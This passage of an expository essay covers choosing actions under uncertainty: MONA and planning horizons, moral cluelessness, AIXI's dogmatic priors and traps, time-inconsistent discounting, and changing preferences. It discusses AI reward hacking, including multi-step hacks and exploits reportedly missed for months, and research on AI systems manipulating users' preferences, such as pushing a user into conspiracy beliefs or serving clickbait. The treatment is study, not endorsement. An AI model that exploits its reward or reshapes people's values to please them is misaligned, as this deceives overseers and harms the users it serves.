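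A shorter horizon is not always safer. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. These totals would result if one path gave rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other gave −1, 10 and −100. The one-step agent would compare 1 with −1 and take the first path, which is better in the long run only by luck. The two-step agent would compare −9 with 9 and take the second. A myopic agent can also stumble into a multi-step reward hack by accident, so no theorem rules out such hacks entirely. A model might also plan ahead even though myopic training didn't reward it for doing so.

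In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time. They thought developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face incident casts some doubt on this reasoning, since OpenAI took months to notice its models' earlier exploits. Whether MONA would have prevented those exploits is unknown, and it might have made the agents less capable at their ordinary work.

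### Planning with an unreliable model

A short horizon can also help when the reward is exactly right, if the agent's forecasts are poor. An agent that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets three steps in a row right 86% of the time and 20 in a row only 36% of the time. Counting rewards far in the future can then make its choices worse.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguished two discount factors that people usually treat as one. The *evaluation* discount factor is part of the problem and determines how good a policy is. The *planning* discount factor is what the agent uses to choose a policy, and it can be lower. In their analysis, the agent estimates from data how often each action leads to each situation, then plans as if those estimates were correct.

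A discount factor *γ* corresponds to an effective horizon of 1/(1 − *γ*) steps, so 0.99 means about 100. Let *H* be the planning horizon and *H*ₑ the evaluation horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound that Jiang and colleagues proved on the loss from planning this way can be rearranged as

loss ≤ (*H*ₑ − *H*) + 2*KH*².

The first term is the cost of ignoring the distant future, and it disappears when the two horizons are equal. The second is the cost of trusting a wrong model. *K* shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. With an evaluation horizon of 100 steps and *K* held fixed as the horizon changes, the bound is:

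| Planning horizon | Planning discount factor | Bound with *K* = 0.01 | Bound with four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 92 | 91 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 87.5 | 81.3 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 100 | 75 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 200 | 100 |

The best planning horizon is 25 steps with less data and 50 with more. The bound is very loose, so it explains the direction of this effect much better than its size. No policy can lose more than 100 points here, and even a tiny problem would need tens of thousands of observations of every action to bring *K* down to 0.01.

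Jiang and colleagues explain the second term as *overfitting*, or mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones. With a planning discount factor of 0 and known rewards, only the greedy policy can look best, whatever the estimate of the future. As the factor approaches 1, many more policies can look best, depending on that estimate. With ten situations and two actions in each, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can look best, so there are far more ways for chance patterns to make a bad policy look best.

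They tested the idea on 1,000 random problems of this size, with an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. The agents learned from 5 to 50 records of ten steps each. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. An agent can't know the best factor in advance, but it can hold back part of its data and test each candidate on it. This did nearly as well as the best fixed factor at every amount of data.

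Such short horizons probably wouldn't suit the farmer or the start-up founder. In the random problems, each action led to one of five situations more or less by chance, so a single choice had few lasting effects and ignoring the distant future did little harm. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari studied which features of the rewards and the environment limit this harm when the model is accurate.

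The effect also appears in newer systems. *HaM-World* (2026) describes an AI system that learns a model of simulated control tasks and uses it to plan. The best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks tested. Extending the horizon from the usual 6 steps to 20 reduced performance on three of them, by 8.8% to 85.8%. The system replans after every real observation, so it can correct its course without predicting far ahead. The horizon can also vary by situation. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) learns how inaccurate the model is around each situation and plans less far ahead where the errors are larger.

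### Which errors each horizon risks

A longer horizon reduces the risk of missing delayed harm, but it adds errors from bad forecasts and gives the agent more opportunities to exploit a flawed reward. More data improves the forecasts, so in Jiang and colleagues' setting a developer can safely lengthen the horizon as the model improves. More data doesn't fix the reward, however, and an agent with a better model is also better at finding multi-step hacks. Improving the model therefore weakens the statistical case for a short horizon but strengthens the case for MONA.

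Optimising over a short horizon alone repeats the farmer's mistake of exhausting the soil. Adding an overseer's approval prevents this when the overseer can foresee the harm, but it replaces the risk that the agent exploits the reward with the risk that the overseer misjudges an action. That exchange is worthwhile if people can judge single steps better than they can measure final results, as in the loan task. It would be a mistake in Go, where the result is beyond dispute and the best moves can baffle experts.

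Both approaches still judge actions by their long-run results. Jiang and colleagues shorten only the horizon used for planning, and in MONA the overseer considers long-run effects instead of the agent. Neither approach helps with a delayed harm that the agent's model doesn't predict and the overseer doesn't foresee.

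## Can an agent know the best action when it cannot foresee the consequences?

Nobody can foresee most of what follows from an action. In a 2000 article, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, the philosopher James Lenman used this fact against *consequentialism*, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his argument. Many actions affect which people come to exist, and many trivial actions lead to actions that do. Each new person's actions then affect more people, so the effects spread through history in ways nobody can trace. The effects people can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so if rightness depends on the total, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly. But nobody seriously doubts that Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, so Lenman concluded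 that consequentialism is false.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) retells a German priest's story about his predecessor, Johann Kühberger, who reportedly said that as a child he had saved another boy from drowning in the Danube, and that the boy was Adolf Hitler. The story is second-hand, but a rescue could clearly have such a result, and no rescuer could foresee it.

Lenman was criticising a moral theory, but the problem he raised applies more widely. Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. Anyone who wants to find the action with the best results therefore has to answer Lenman's argument about what people can know.

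### Best in fact and best on the evidence

"The best action" can mean the one that will have the best consequences, or the one with the highest expected value given what the agent knows when choosing. A doctor who prescribes the drug with the best record has chosen well on the evidence, even if the patient has a rare fatal reaction.

Greaves thinks people are clueless about which action is in fact best. Her example is someone who stops on the way home to help an old woman cross the road. This delays both of them, and then other people, by a few seconds. A few seconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg, so a different child may be born, and everything that child does becomes a consequence of the help. The number of people affected grows with each generation, so the effects do not fade over time, contrary to what some philosophers have hoped.

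The agent also can't count on unforeseen effects to cancel out, because they do so only partly. Suppose helping has a direct benefit of 1 and 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. The average size of the side effects' total, ignoring its sign, is about 80, and it grows with the square root of the number of effects. Helping then has only a 50.4% chance of turning out better than walking past.

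According to the expected-value reply, each side effect has an expected value of 0, so all 10,000 together add nothing to the expected value, and helping still has an expected advantage of 1. Helping is clearly the better choice on the evidence, although it is barely more likely than not to turn out better. The MIT notes make the related point that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

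There may be no fact about which action has the best actual consequences. Greaves assumes determinism, so that each precisely described action would lead to exactly one future, but says her main points don't depend on this assumption. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, considers the foundations of the idea that each action would lead to one particular future highly dubious, and thinks this is a worse problem for consequentialism than cluelessness. He examines three ways to rescue the theory. Two replace actual consequences with probabilities, and the third counts only short-term consequences described in fairly general terms.

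### Why the unknown effects are supposed to cancel

The reply needs a reason for treating each side effect as equally likely to be good or bad. Helping the old woman might lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but for every story in which it does, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. Greaves argues that people should therefore give the two stories equal probability.

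This is a use of the *principle of indifference*, the rule that people should give equal probability to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejected the principle, as many philosophers do, because the probabilities it produces depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose all you know about a book is that its cover is a single colour. Under the principle, the probability that it is red is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are ten named colours, including red.

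Greaves answers that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. People rely on something like the principle whenever they assign an even chance of heads to a coin they know nothing about. She argues that medical statistics depend on it too, since researchers usually start from a prior that favours no particular result. She can't say exactly which restricted version is correct, but she thinks it obviously applies to the old woman's case. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) is less confident, arguing that nobody can defend the principle independently but that all practical reasoning would collapse without it.

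The defence seems good enough in the old woman's case, because rejecting it would mean allowing someone to be 90% sure, for no reason, that helping her will produce the dictator.

### Complex cluelessness

Greaves calls cases like the old woman's *simple cluelessness* and thinks they pose no real problem. In *complex cluelessness*, a person has some reason to think that one action's unforeseen effects will tend to be much better than the other's, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

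Mogensen's main example compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity could achieve something as good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. If only the direct effects mattered, the malaria charity would clearly be the better choice.

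But saving children's lives also affects the size of the population. More children survive, yet parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. Some studies find that the fall in births fully offsets the lives saved, while others find that it offsets only some of them. Even if the effect on population size were known, it would be unclear whether a larger population is good, since it may strain the environment but may also produce more inventions. The bednets could have political effects too, since governments may do less for public health if foreign donors pay for it.

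The principle of indifference doesn't help here because the evidence about environmental damage is nothing like the evidence about inventions, whereas the dictator stories were mirror images of each other. Having arguments on both sides is no reason to assign each side a probability of exactly 50%.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Greaves, however, points out that governments deciding on a war, and people choosing a job or deciding whether to have children, also face conflicting reasons with no agreed way to weigh them. Most of them use their judgement and aren't especially troubled. She suggests that either donors worry too much or something other than the conflict of reasons troubles them.

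### Probabilities that are not single numbers

One response to complex cluelessness is to use *imprecise probabilities*. The agent uses the set of all probability assignments that the evidence does not rule out, instead of choosing one. Someone who knows that a coin is bent, but not how, might use every probability of heads from 30% to 70%.

Suppose that, compared with granting wishes, bednets have a direct benefit of 1. Suppose also that their long-run effects are worth either +100 or −100, and that *p* is the probability of the good result. The expected advantage of bednets is

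1 + 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 99.

If *p* is exactly 50%, the advantage is 1 and the donor should choose bednets. If the evidence allows any value from 40% to 60%, the advantage could be anything from −19 to 21.

Mogensen examines the *maximality rule*, under which an agent prefers one action to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Here the donor prefers neither charity, so both are permissible and neither is best. This differs from a tie, where a small bonus to either option would make it the better one. Even if the direct benefit of bednets rises from 1 to 2, the advantage ranges from −18 to 22, so the donor still has no preference.

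The long-run stakes make such ranges hard to avoid. Mogensen cites philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If that is even roughly right, an effect on extinction risk too small to measure could outweigh everything GiveWell counts. Donating to prevent extinction instead may not solve the problem, because there is little evidence about which efforts would work.

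Mogensen doesn't claim to have proved that donors have no reason to prefer bednets. His argument works only if the set of probabilities includes at least one that favours granting wishes, and he bases this partly on intuition, since there is no accepted method for deciding which probabilities belong in the set. He also says he is inclined to believe the usual charity rankings are correct, but doesn't know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty.

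The maximality rule has an awkward consequence of its own, which Mogensen takes from Adam Elga. Suppose a person's probabilities of rain run from 20% to 80%. Bet A wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, while bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But the expected value of each bet runs from −$5 to $10, so the rule permits the person to refuse A and then refuse B, giving up the certain $5. Other decision rules avoid this but have other drawbacks.

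Greaves is not satisfied with a rule that permits both actions, because it makes the donor's position too much like that of Buridan's ass, the donkey in the story that starved between two equally good piles of hay. People usually choose between equal options without discomfort, but the donor's choice remains troubling. She finds it more promising to say that it is *indeterminate* which action is permissible, since this would explain the discomfort.

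An agent can also keep precise probabilities. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) treats the problem as one of *fragile* beliefs, which can shift considerably with a little more evidence or thought. In the bednet example, a donor at 50% should choose bednets, which have an expected advantage of 1, but at 49% the advantage is −1 and the donor should choose wishes. This view always allows a best action on the evidence. But two reasonable people could arrive at 49% and 50% from the same evidence, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

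### Rules of thumb and unimagined outcomes

People have to choose even when the theory gives no answer. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) distinguish the problem of paralysis, when an agent can't decide at all, from the problem that working out the long-run effects of every choice would demand far too much. They look for a solution in the difference between *substantive* rationality, which is about whether the choice is right given one's aims, and *procedural* rationality, which is about whether one reached it in a sensible way. A *heuristic*, or rule of thumb, can be a sensible way to decide even if it ignores most of what matters.

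Rules such as "keep promises" have a good record in ordinary life, even in situations nobody planned for. *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks why this record should carry over to effects in the very distant future. The question is fair, because people developed these rules where they could see the results. Following such rules is still a reasonable way to live, but it doesn't identify the action with the best long-run consequences.

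An agent may also be *unaware* of some possibilities, meaning it has never thought of them and so can't give them a probability. If people in 1700 had listed the possible long-run effects of burning coal, they would have left out climate change. Suppose a donor lists every outcome she can think of, and charity A does 5 points better than charity B on average across them. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that something not on the list will happen. A is the worse choice overall if it does more than 45 points worse than B on average in those cases, but she has no way to estimate that average.

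*Should you go with your best guess?* argues that beliefs should be indeterminate when the information doesn't support a precise probability. In the discussion below the post, its author refers readers to a separate series on unawareness for the argument that beliefs about practical questions should be severely indeterminate. Unawareness is a good reason to distrust precise long-run estimates. It doesn't justify ignoring direct benefits that people can observe, but it makes it harder to show that those benefits determine which action is best.

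### An agent that never finds out

A learning agent can try an action and see what happens, which might seem to give it an advantage over a donor. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed a theoretical agent called AIXI to learn in the most general way possible. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives each a prior probability above zero, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers have compared real agents to it as an ideal.

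*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this ideal agent can behave terribly with an unfortunate prior. A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent can stay where it is, where it receives a reward of 0.3 at every step, or leave permanently. After it leaves, the reward at every step is 1 in a good world and 0 in a bad world. The agent is 80% sure it is in the bad world.

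Leaving has an expected reward of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 per step, so the agent stays and receives 0.3. It would have received 0.3 in either world, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the bad world is now

(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8,

exactly what it was before. The next step is the same, and so is every step after it. If the world is actually good, the agent loses 0.7 per step for ever and never discovers its mistake. It also predicts its own rewards perfectly, so nothing it observes gives it a reason to doubt its beliefs.

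Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior *dogmatic*. They proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, and any threshold *ε* above 0, some prior makes AIXI follow that policy as long as it expects an average reward above *ε* from doing so. The prior puts a large weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. This weight stays at 1/(1 + *ε*) while the agent follows the policy. With *ε* = 0.25 it is 80%, as in the example, and with *ε* = 0.01 it is 99%.

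A dogmatic prior still gives some probability to every computable environment, but that isn't enough to protect the agent. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent has to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s. The prior can make it follow a policy that gets only a third of them right, when random guessing would get half. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because later punishment can't deter it.

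A bad prior does much less harm in prediction alone than in choosing actions. A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever the forecast was, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Donors are in a similar position, since they never see how history would have gone if they had given to a different charity.

It is hard to state a rule that excludes dogmatic priors, though Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. AIXI's prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, so it depends on the choice of *universal Turing machine*, which is roughly a choice of programming language. One could require that the chosen language and a standard one can each imitate the other with little extra code. For *ε* = 0.01, however, the dogmatic language needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the standard one. The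 extra code needed in the other direction depends partly on the complexity of the policy, and a very simple policy, such as doing nothing, adds little. The rule also depends on which language is chosen as the standard.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

If the best policy depends on the prior, policies could instead be judged by Pareto optimality, which doesn't need one. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all computable ones.

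If a rival does better than some policy in one environment, the two must act differently at some point. There is a computable environment that leads up to that point and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as the original policy does, and 0 forever to any other agent. The rival does worse there, so it can't be at least as good in every computable environment. The same argument applies to any two policies, so no policy, even one of doing nothing, can be ruled out on the grounds that a rival is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere.

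Another standard is *Legg-Hutter intelligence*, the reward a policy can expect across all computable environments, weighted by a prior. AIXI has the highest possible score when scored with its own prior. With a different prior, AIXI can score almost as low as possible, and a policy that does nothing can score almost as high as possible. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a prior.

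These results imply that an agent can't identify the best policy by reasoning alone, without assumptions about which environments are likely. Some policies can still be better than others in the actual world, and an engineer who knows something about the environment can rule out most of the absurd ones.

### Traps and exploration

The agent that stayed at 0.3 could have learned the truth by leaving once. *Exploration* means taking an action to learn from it, even if another action currently looks better. If the agent could leave for one step and come back, exploring would be an 80% chance of losing 0.3 once, against a 20% chance of gaining 0.7 at every step from then on. With a discount factor *γ*, this is worthwhile if

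0.2 × 0.7/(1 − *γ*) > 0.8 × 0.3,

which holds when *γ* is above 5/12, or about 0.42. Even a fairly impatient agent would explore.

In the original example, the agent can't come back because the bad world contains a *trap*, a situation that an agent can't escape once it has entered. Patience then makes no difference, since at every discount factor leaving has an expected reward of 0.2 per step, compared with 0.3 for staying.

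Researchers have tried to ensure that agents explore enough by requiring *asymptotic optimality*. In the strong form, the gap in expected future reward between the agent's policy and the best policy, measured from the agent's current situation, must shrink to zero. No agent can achieve this in all computable environments. In the weak form, only the average gap over time must shrink to zero. BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added exploration, achieves this.

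The weak form has a serious flaw, which the two worlds make visible. The table gives the gap in reward per step:

| | Good world | Bad world |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that always stays | 0.7 for ever | 0 |
| Agent that leaves at some point | 0 after leaving | 0 after leaving |

In the bad world, the agent that leaves receives nothing forever, but it still satisfies the criterion. Its gap is 0 because no policy could do better from inside the trap. An agent that never leaves fails the criterion in the good world. The two worlds look identical until the agent leaves, so the only way to satisfy the criterion in both is to leave eventually, even if the agent is 99.9% sure that leaving means ruin.

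Leike and Hutter make the same criticism in general terms. An agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal by entering traps, and BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it assigns a very high probability to their being extremely harmful or dangerous. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter later proved a stronger result. Under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

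An agent that may face traps therefore can't safely learn everything it needs to know. It may never discover a much better action if it explores too little, but exploring enough to be sure of discovering one may ruin it first. How much it should explore depends on how likely traps are, and it can't learn this by trial and error without risking falling into a trap.

### What the positive results require

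AIXI's predictions of the value of its own policy eventually become accurate in any computable environment, provided it keeps following that policy. This guarantee doesn't cover actions it doesn't take, and the agent that stayed at 0.3 would still meet it.

A stronger guarantee holds if the environment is an *ergodic* Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. "Ergodic" means, roughly, that the agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. In such an environment, a Bayesian agent's performance approaches that of the best policy, provided its effective horizon grows without limit. The growing horizon matters because an agent with a fixed discount factor of 0.4 would never explore in the example, even if it could come back. As the horizon lengthens, the discount factor eventually passes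 5/12 and exploring becomes worthwhile.

Many of the decisions people care about most can't be made by trial and error. Nobody can rerun history to compare two charities, and a pilot can't crash an aircraft to learn how it handles. In *Control-Oriented Learning on the Fly*, Ornik, Israel and Topcu (2017) studied how to control a system that has just changed in unknown ways when there is only one attempt. Their motivating case was a real aircraft that lost a wing in a collision and still landed safely.

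Ornik and colleagues' method makes very small test movements to learn how the controls currently work, steers in the direction that looks best, and repeats the process after a short interval. It replaces the long-run goal with a score for how well things appear to be going at the moment, such as how steeply the aircraft is descending. They assume that each control's effect is proportional to how far it is moved, and that there are limits on how fast the system can move and how sharply its behaviour can change from one place to the next. If these limits are known, the method can keep the score as close as desired to the best available at each moment.

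That guarantee covers only what looks best at the time. In one example, a system has to stay out of a dangerous region but can move only along a curved path that its controller doesn't know about. One direction at first takes it away from the danger faster, so the controller chooses it, but the path then curves round into the region. The small test movements can't reveal this in advance, because they show only how the system behaves where it already is.

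## What is the best action when the standard of "best" is disputed or changes?

Better information would help an agent that can't foresee the consequences of its actions, but it wouldn't always settle what to do. People can agree about every possible outcome and still disagree about which action is best, and a person can disagree with their own earlier judgement.

### Three rules, three answers

Suppose someone must choose among three investments, and the result depends only on whether the economy grows or shrinks. The numbers measure how much the person values each result, so they already reflect any dislike of losing money.

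| Option | Economy grows | Economy shrinks | Average at even odds | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Z | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 3 |

Someone who maximises expected value picks X. Someone who follows the *maximin* rule picks Y, the option with the best worst result. Someone who follows the *minimax regret* rule picks the option whose largest *regret* is lowest, where regret is the gap between what an option pays and the most that any option would have paid in the same circumstances. That option is Z, which has a regret of 2 if the economy grows (8 instead of 10) and 3 if it shrinks (1 instead of 4). Its largest regret is therefore 3, the lowest of the three options.

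Each rule has a known weakness. Expected value needs probabilities, which may depend on a prior that nobody can justify, and here it favours X only if growth is more than 40% likely. Maximin depends only on the worst result, so it would still select Y if X paid 1,000 in a growing economy. Adding an unattractive option can change which investment minimax regret selects. Suppose a fourth investment pays 14 if the economy grows and loses 10 if it shrinks. None of the rules selects it, but it raises Z's largest regret to 6 and leaves X's at 4, so minimax regret now selects X instead of Z.

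There is also a direct argument against Z. Someone who rolls a die, taking X on a 1 to 4 and Y on a 5 or 6, will average 8 if the economy grows and 1.33 if it shrinks, which is as good as Z in one case and better in the other. This argument will persuade people who judge a gamble by its average, but someone who cares most about the worst result may not accept that test.

This makes it hard to choose between the rules by looking at their results, because comparing results requires a standard, and the rules differ on what that standard should be.

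### When the ranking changes with the date

A person can also follow a single rule and still reverse their choice as time passes. The farmer deciding whether to rest his fields used *exponential* discounting, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward's value by the same factor. Under *hyperbolic* discounting, the first few days of delay shrink it by a larger proportion than later days do. The lecture notes *Time Preferences* give a common form, which multiplies a reward's value by 1/(1 + *k* × delay).

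With *k* = 0.2 per day, a reward is worth its face value divided by (1 + 0.2 × days of delay). Suppose someone can have 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31:

| Day of judgement | Value of 100 on day 30 | Value of 110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| Day 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Day 30 | 100 | 91.7 |

On day 0 the person plans to wait for the 110. From day 26 they prefer the 100, although they have learned nothing new and the rewards have not changed. This is *time inconsistency*, which Strotz (1955) brought to economists' attention in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*.

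Exponential discounting never causes such a reversal. With a daily discount factor of 0.95, the two rewards are worth 21.5 and 22.4 on day 0, and 100 and 104.5 on day 30, so the later reward is always worth 4.5% more. A less patient person, with a factor of 0.9, would always prefer the 100. A person with either factor can make a plan on day 0 and still agree with it on day 30.

The reversal also occurs in a simpler model, *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this model as adding an extra penalty to every reward that isn't immediate. If the penalty multiplies later rewards by 0.8 and there is no other discounting, 110 tomorrow is worth 88, so the person prefers 100 today. But if both rewards are in the future, the 110 is worth 88 and the 100 is worth 80, so the person prefers to wait for the 110.

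The philosopher Derek Parfit gives an everyday example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He decides that in five minutes he will tear a plaster off his leg, because a moment of agony is better than the long discomfort of easing it off. When the moment comes, he changes his mind.

Someone who expects such a reversal can commit in advance, for example by asking a friend to hold the money until day 31. On day 0 this looks sensible, but on day 30 the same person would pay to undo it. One argument for waiting is that the person preferred it for most of the month and will probably be glad of the extra 10 afterwards. This argument counts the person's preferences on every date, so someone who thinks only the preferences at the moment of choice matter will reject it.

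### When the person's values change

The person in the last example always wanted money and changed only how they weighed delay, but people's values can change too. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. Years later, his ideals have faded and he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

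Someone who receives a promise can ordinarily release the other person from it. A familiar exception is a smoker who makes a friend promise to withhold cigarettes. The friend may ignore later begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. But the middle-aged landowner may be thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that his wife could see him as a later self, different from the young man she made the promise to, and therefore unable to release her from it. On this view, a person's earlier and later selves can have more or less in common.

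Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, turns a similar idea into a decision rule. A person is treated like a group made up of their past, present and future selves. The value of an outcome is the weighted average of what these selves think of it:

*U*(outcome) = *α*₁*U*₁(outcome) + … + *α*ₙ*U*ₙ(outcome), where the weights *α* add up to 1.

In one of Pettigrew's cases, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Conservation suits her current values, while police work would leave little room for self-direction. But people tend to adopt values that fit their jobs, and she expects to value conformity more if she joins the police. In Pettigrew's illustrative numbers, if she chooses conservation work, all her selves value it at 6. If she chooses police work, her past and present selves value it at 2 and her future self values it at 18.

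If *w* is the weight of Aneri's future self, police work is worth 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, which is more than conservation's 6 if *w* is above 1/4. With equal weights for her three selves, police work is worth about 7.3. If she counts only her present values, she should choose conservation.

So the rule gives an answer only after someone sets the weights. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who are closely connected to the present one, including through shared values. This makes it harder to justify a bad situation on the grounds that the person will learn to like it.

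Pettigrew applies the same idea to Fernando, who can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity but expects to prefer keeping it for his children when he retires. Suppose present Fernando values committing at 6 and not committing at 4, while future Fernando values them at 2 and 8. Committing is better as long as his future self has a weight below 1/4. If future Fernando instead valued not committing at 80, the limit would fall to 1/40. It would be odd if a future self could determine the choice by becoming more extreme, so Pettigrew also lets the weight shrink as the values move further apart. This works only if the weight falls quickly enough, and the weighted average does not guarantee that.

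The rule also assumes that the numbers of different selves are on a common scale, so that Aneri's 18 as a police officer represents nine times as much as her present 2. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can make such comparisons, even within one life.

### When an AI system can change the person

An AI system that helps someone over a long period faces the same problem and may also cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant rewarded in training for her future satisfaction may also have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice may end up truly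 satisfied with an assistant that her earlier self would have found horrifying.

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has only one reward function. The dynamic-reward version adds a set of *cognitive states*, written *θ*. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each has its own reward function *R*_*θ*, and the AI's action can affect both the next situation and the person's next cognitive state:

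*P*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*).

A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state *θ* if it maximises expected total reward when *R*_*θ* scores every step, including steps at which the person is in another state. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. His rewards are:

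| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob's original reward function favours never showing him the material, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while the other favours always showing it. No policy is best under both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system maximises the total reward from Bob, who judges each step by the preferences he has at that step. Doing nothing gives a reward of 10 per step. Showing him the theories gives −100 at the first step, but 100 at every later step because he has changed. Over two steps, doing nothing totals 20 and influencing him totals 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, and over ten they are 100 and 800. If Bob objected more strongly at first, influencing him would still give the higher total, but only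 over more steps. With a first reward of −1,000, it would do so over 13 steps or more.

The original Bob could try to prevent this by exaggerating his objection in proportion to the length of the interaction. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the other Bob could exaggerate too, and the contest would never end.

A second case has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the original Bob but with the energised Diana. If these intuitions are right, a formula that uses only the numbers will be wrong about at least one of the cases, because it has to treat them alike.

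### Eight objectives and where they fail

Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone chooses an objective, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a best policy, provided the situation includes the full history. Choosing the objective is the difficult part, and they compare eight candidates on several small examples, including Bob's. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life once he had it. In a third, a recommendation system can offer clickbait, which attracts users at first but makes them lose trust in it.

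| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Turns Bob into one even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can keep people from changing their minds, and pushes Derek into a life he hates |
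| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Can't help people improve their preferences beyond that, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only choice |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Offers clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
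| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and it can still push Derek |
| ParetoUD | All the person's possible cognitive states, each with a veto | Often leaves doing nothing as the only choice |

*Real-time reward* resembles training a recommendation system on clicks as they happen. It is appealing because it judges each moment by what the person wants at that moment, but it gives the system an incentive to change people so that they are easier to please.

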